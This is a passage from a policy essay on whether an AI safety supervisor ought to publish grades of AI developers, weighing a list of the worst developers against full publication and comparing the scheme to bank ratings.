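Such a list could also point attackers to the developers with the weakest security before they had fixed it. The supervisor could reduce this danger by leaving out companies whose main fault was poor security until they had repaired it, but the list would then omit some of the most dangerous developers. Developers that narrowly avoided being listed might present their absence as proof of safety. If the worst developers were abroad or gave their models away, naming them might change little.

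#### Every grade

Publishing all the grades would give even the best developers a reason to improve and let careful companies prove their claims. American banks cannot advertise their ratings, but AI developers already compete partly on their reputation for safety. The signers of the November statement accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. A credible official grade would make such branding easier to check, particularly if it showed separate results for different risks.

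The objection to precise grades is that they would suggest knowledge nobody has. With so few serious incidents to learn from, a supervisor could easily reward companies for good paperwork, or persuade all of them to adopt the same mistaken safety methods, much as the banks in Dogra and Rhee's model crowd into one line of business. The supervisor could limit the damage by publishing the evidence behind each result where safe, withholding the security grade until the developer had fixed any fault found, and revising its methods as incidents accumulated.
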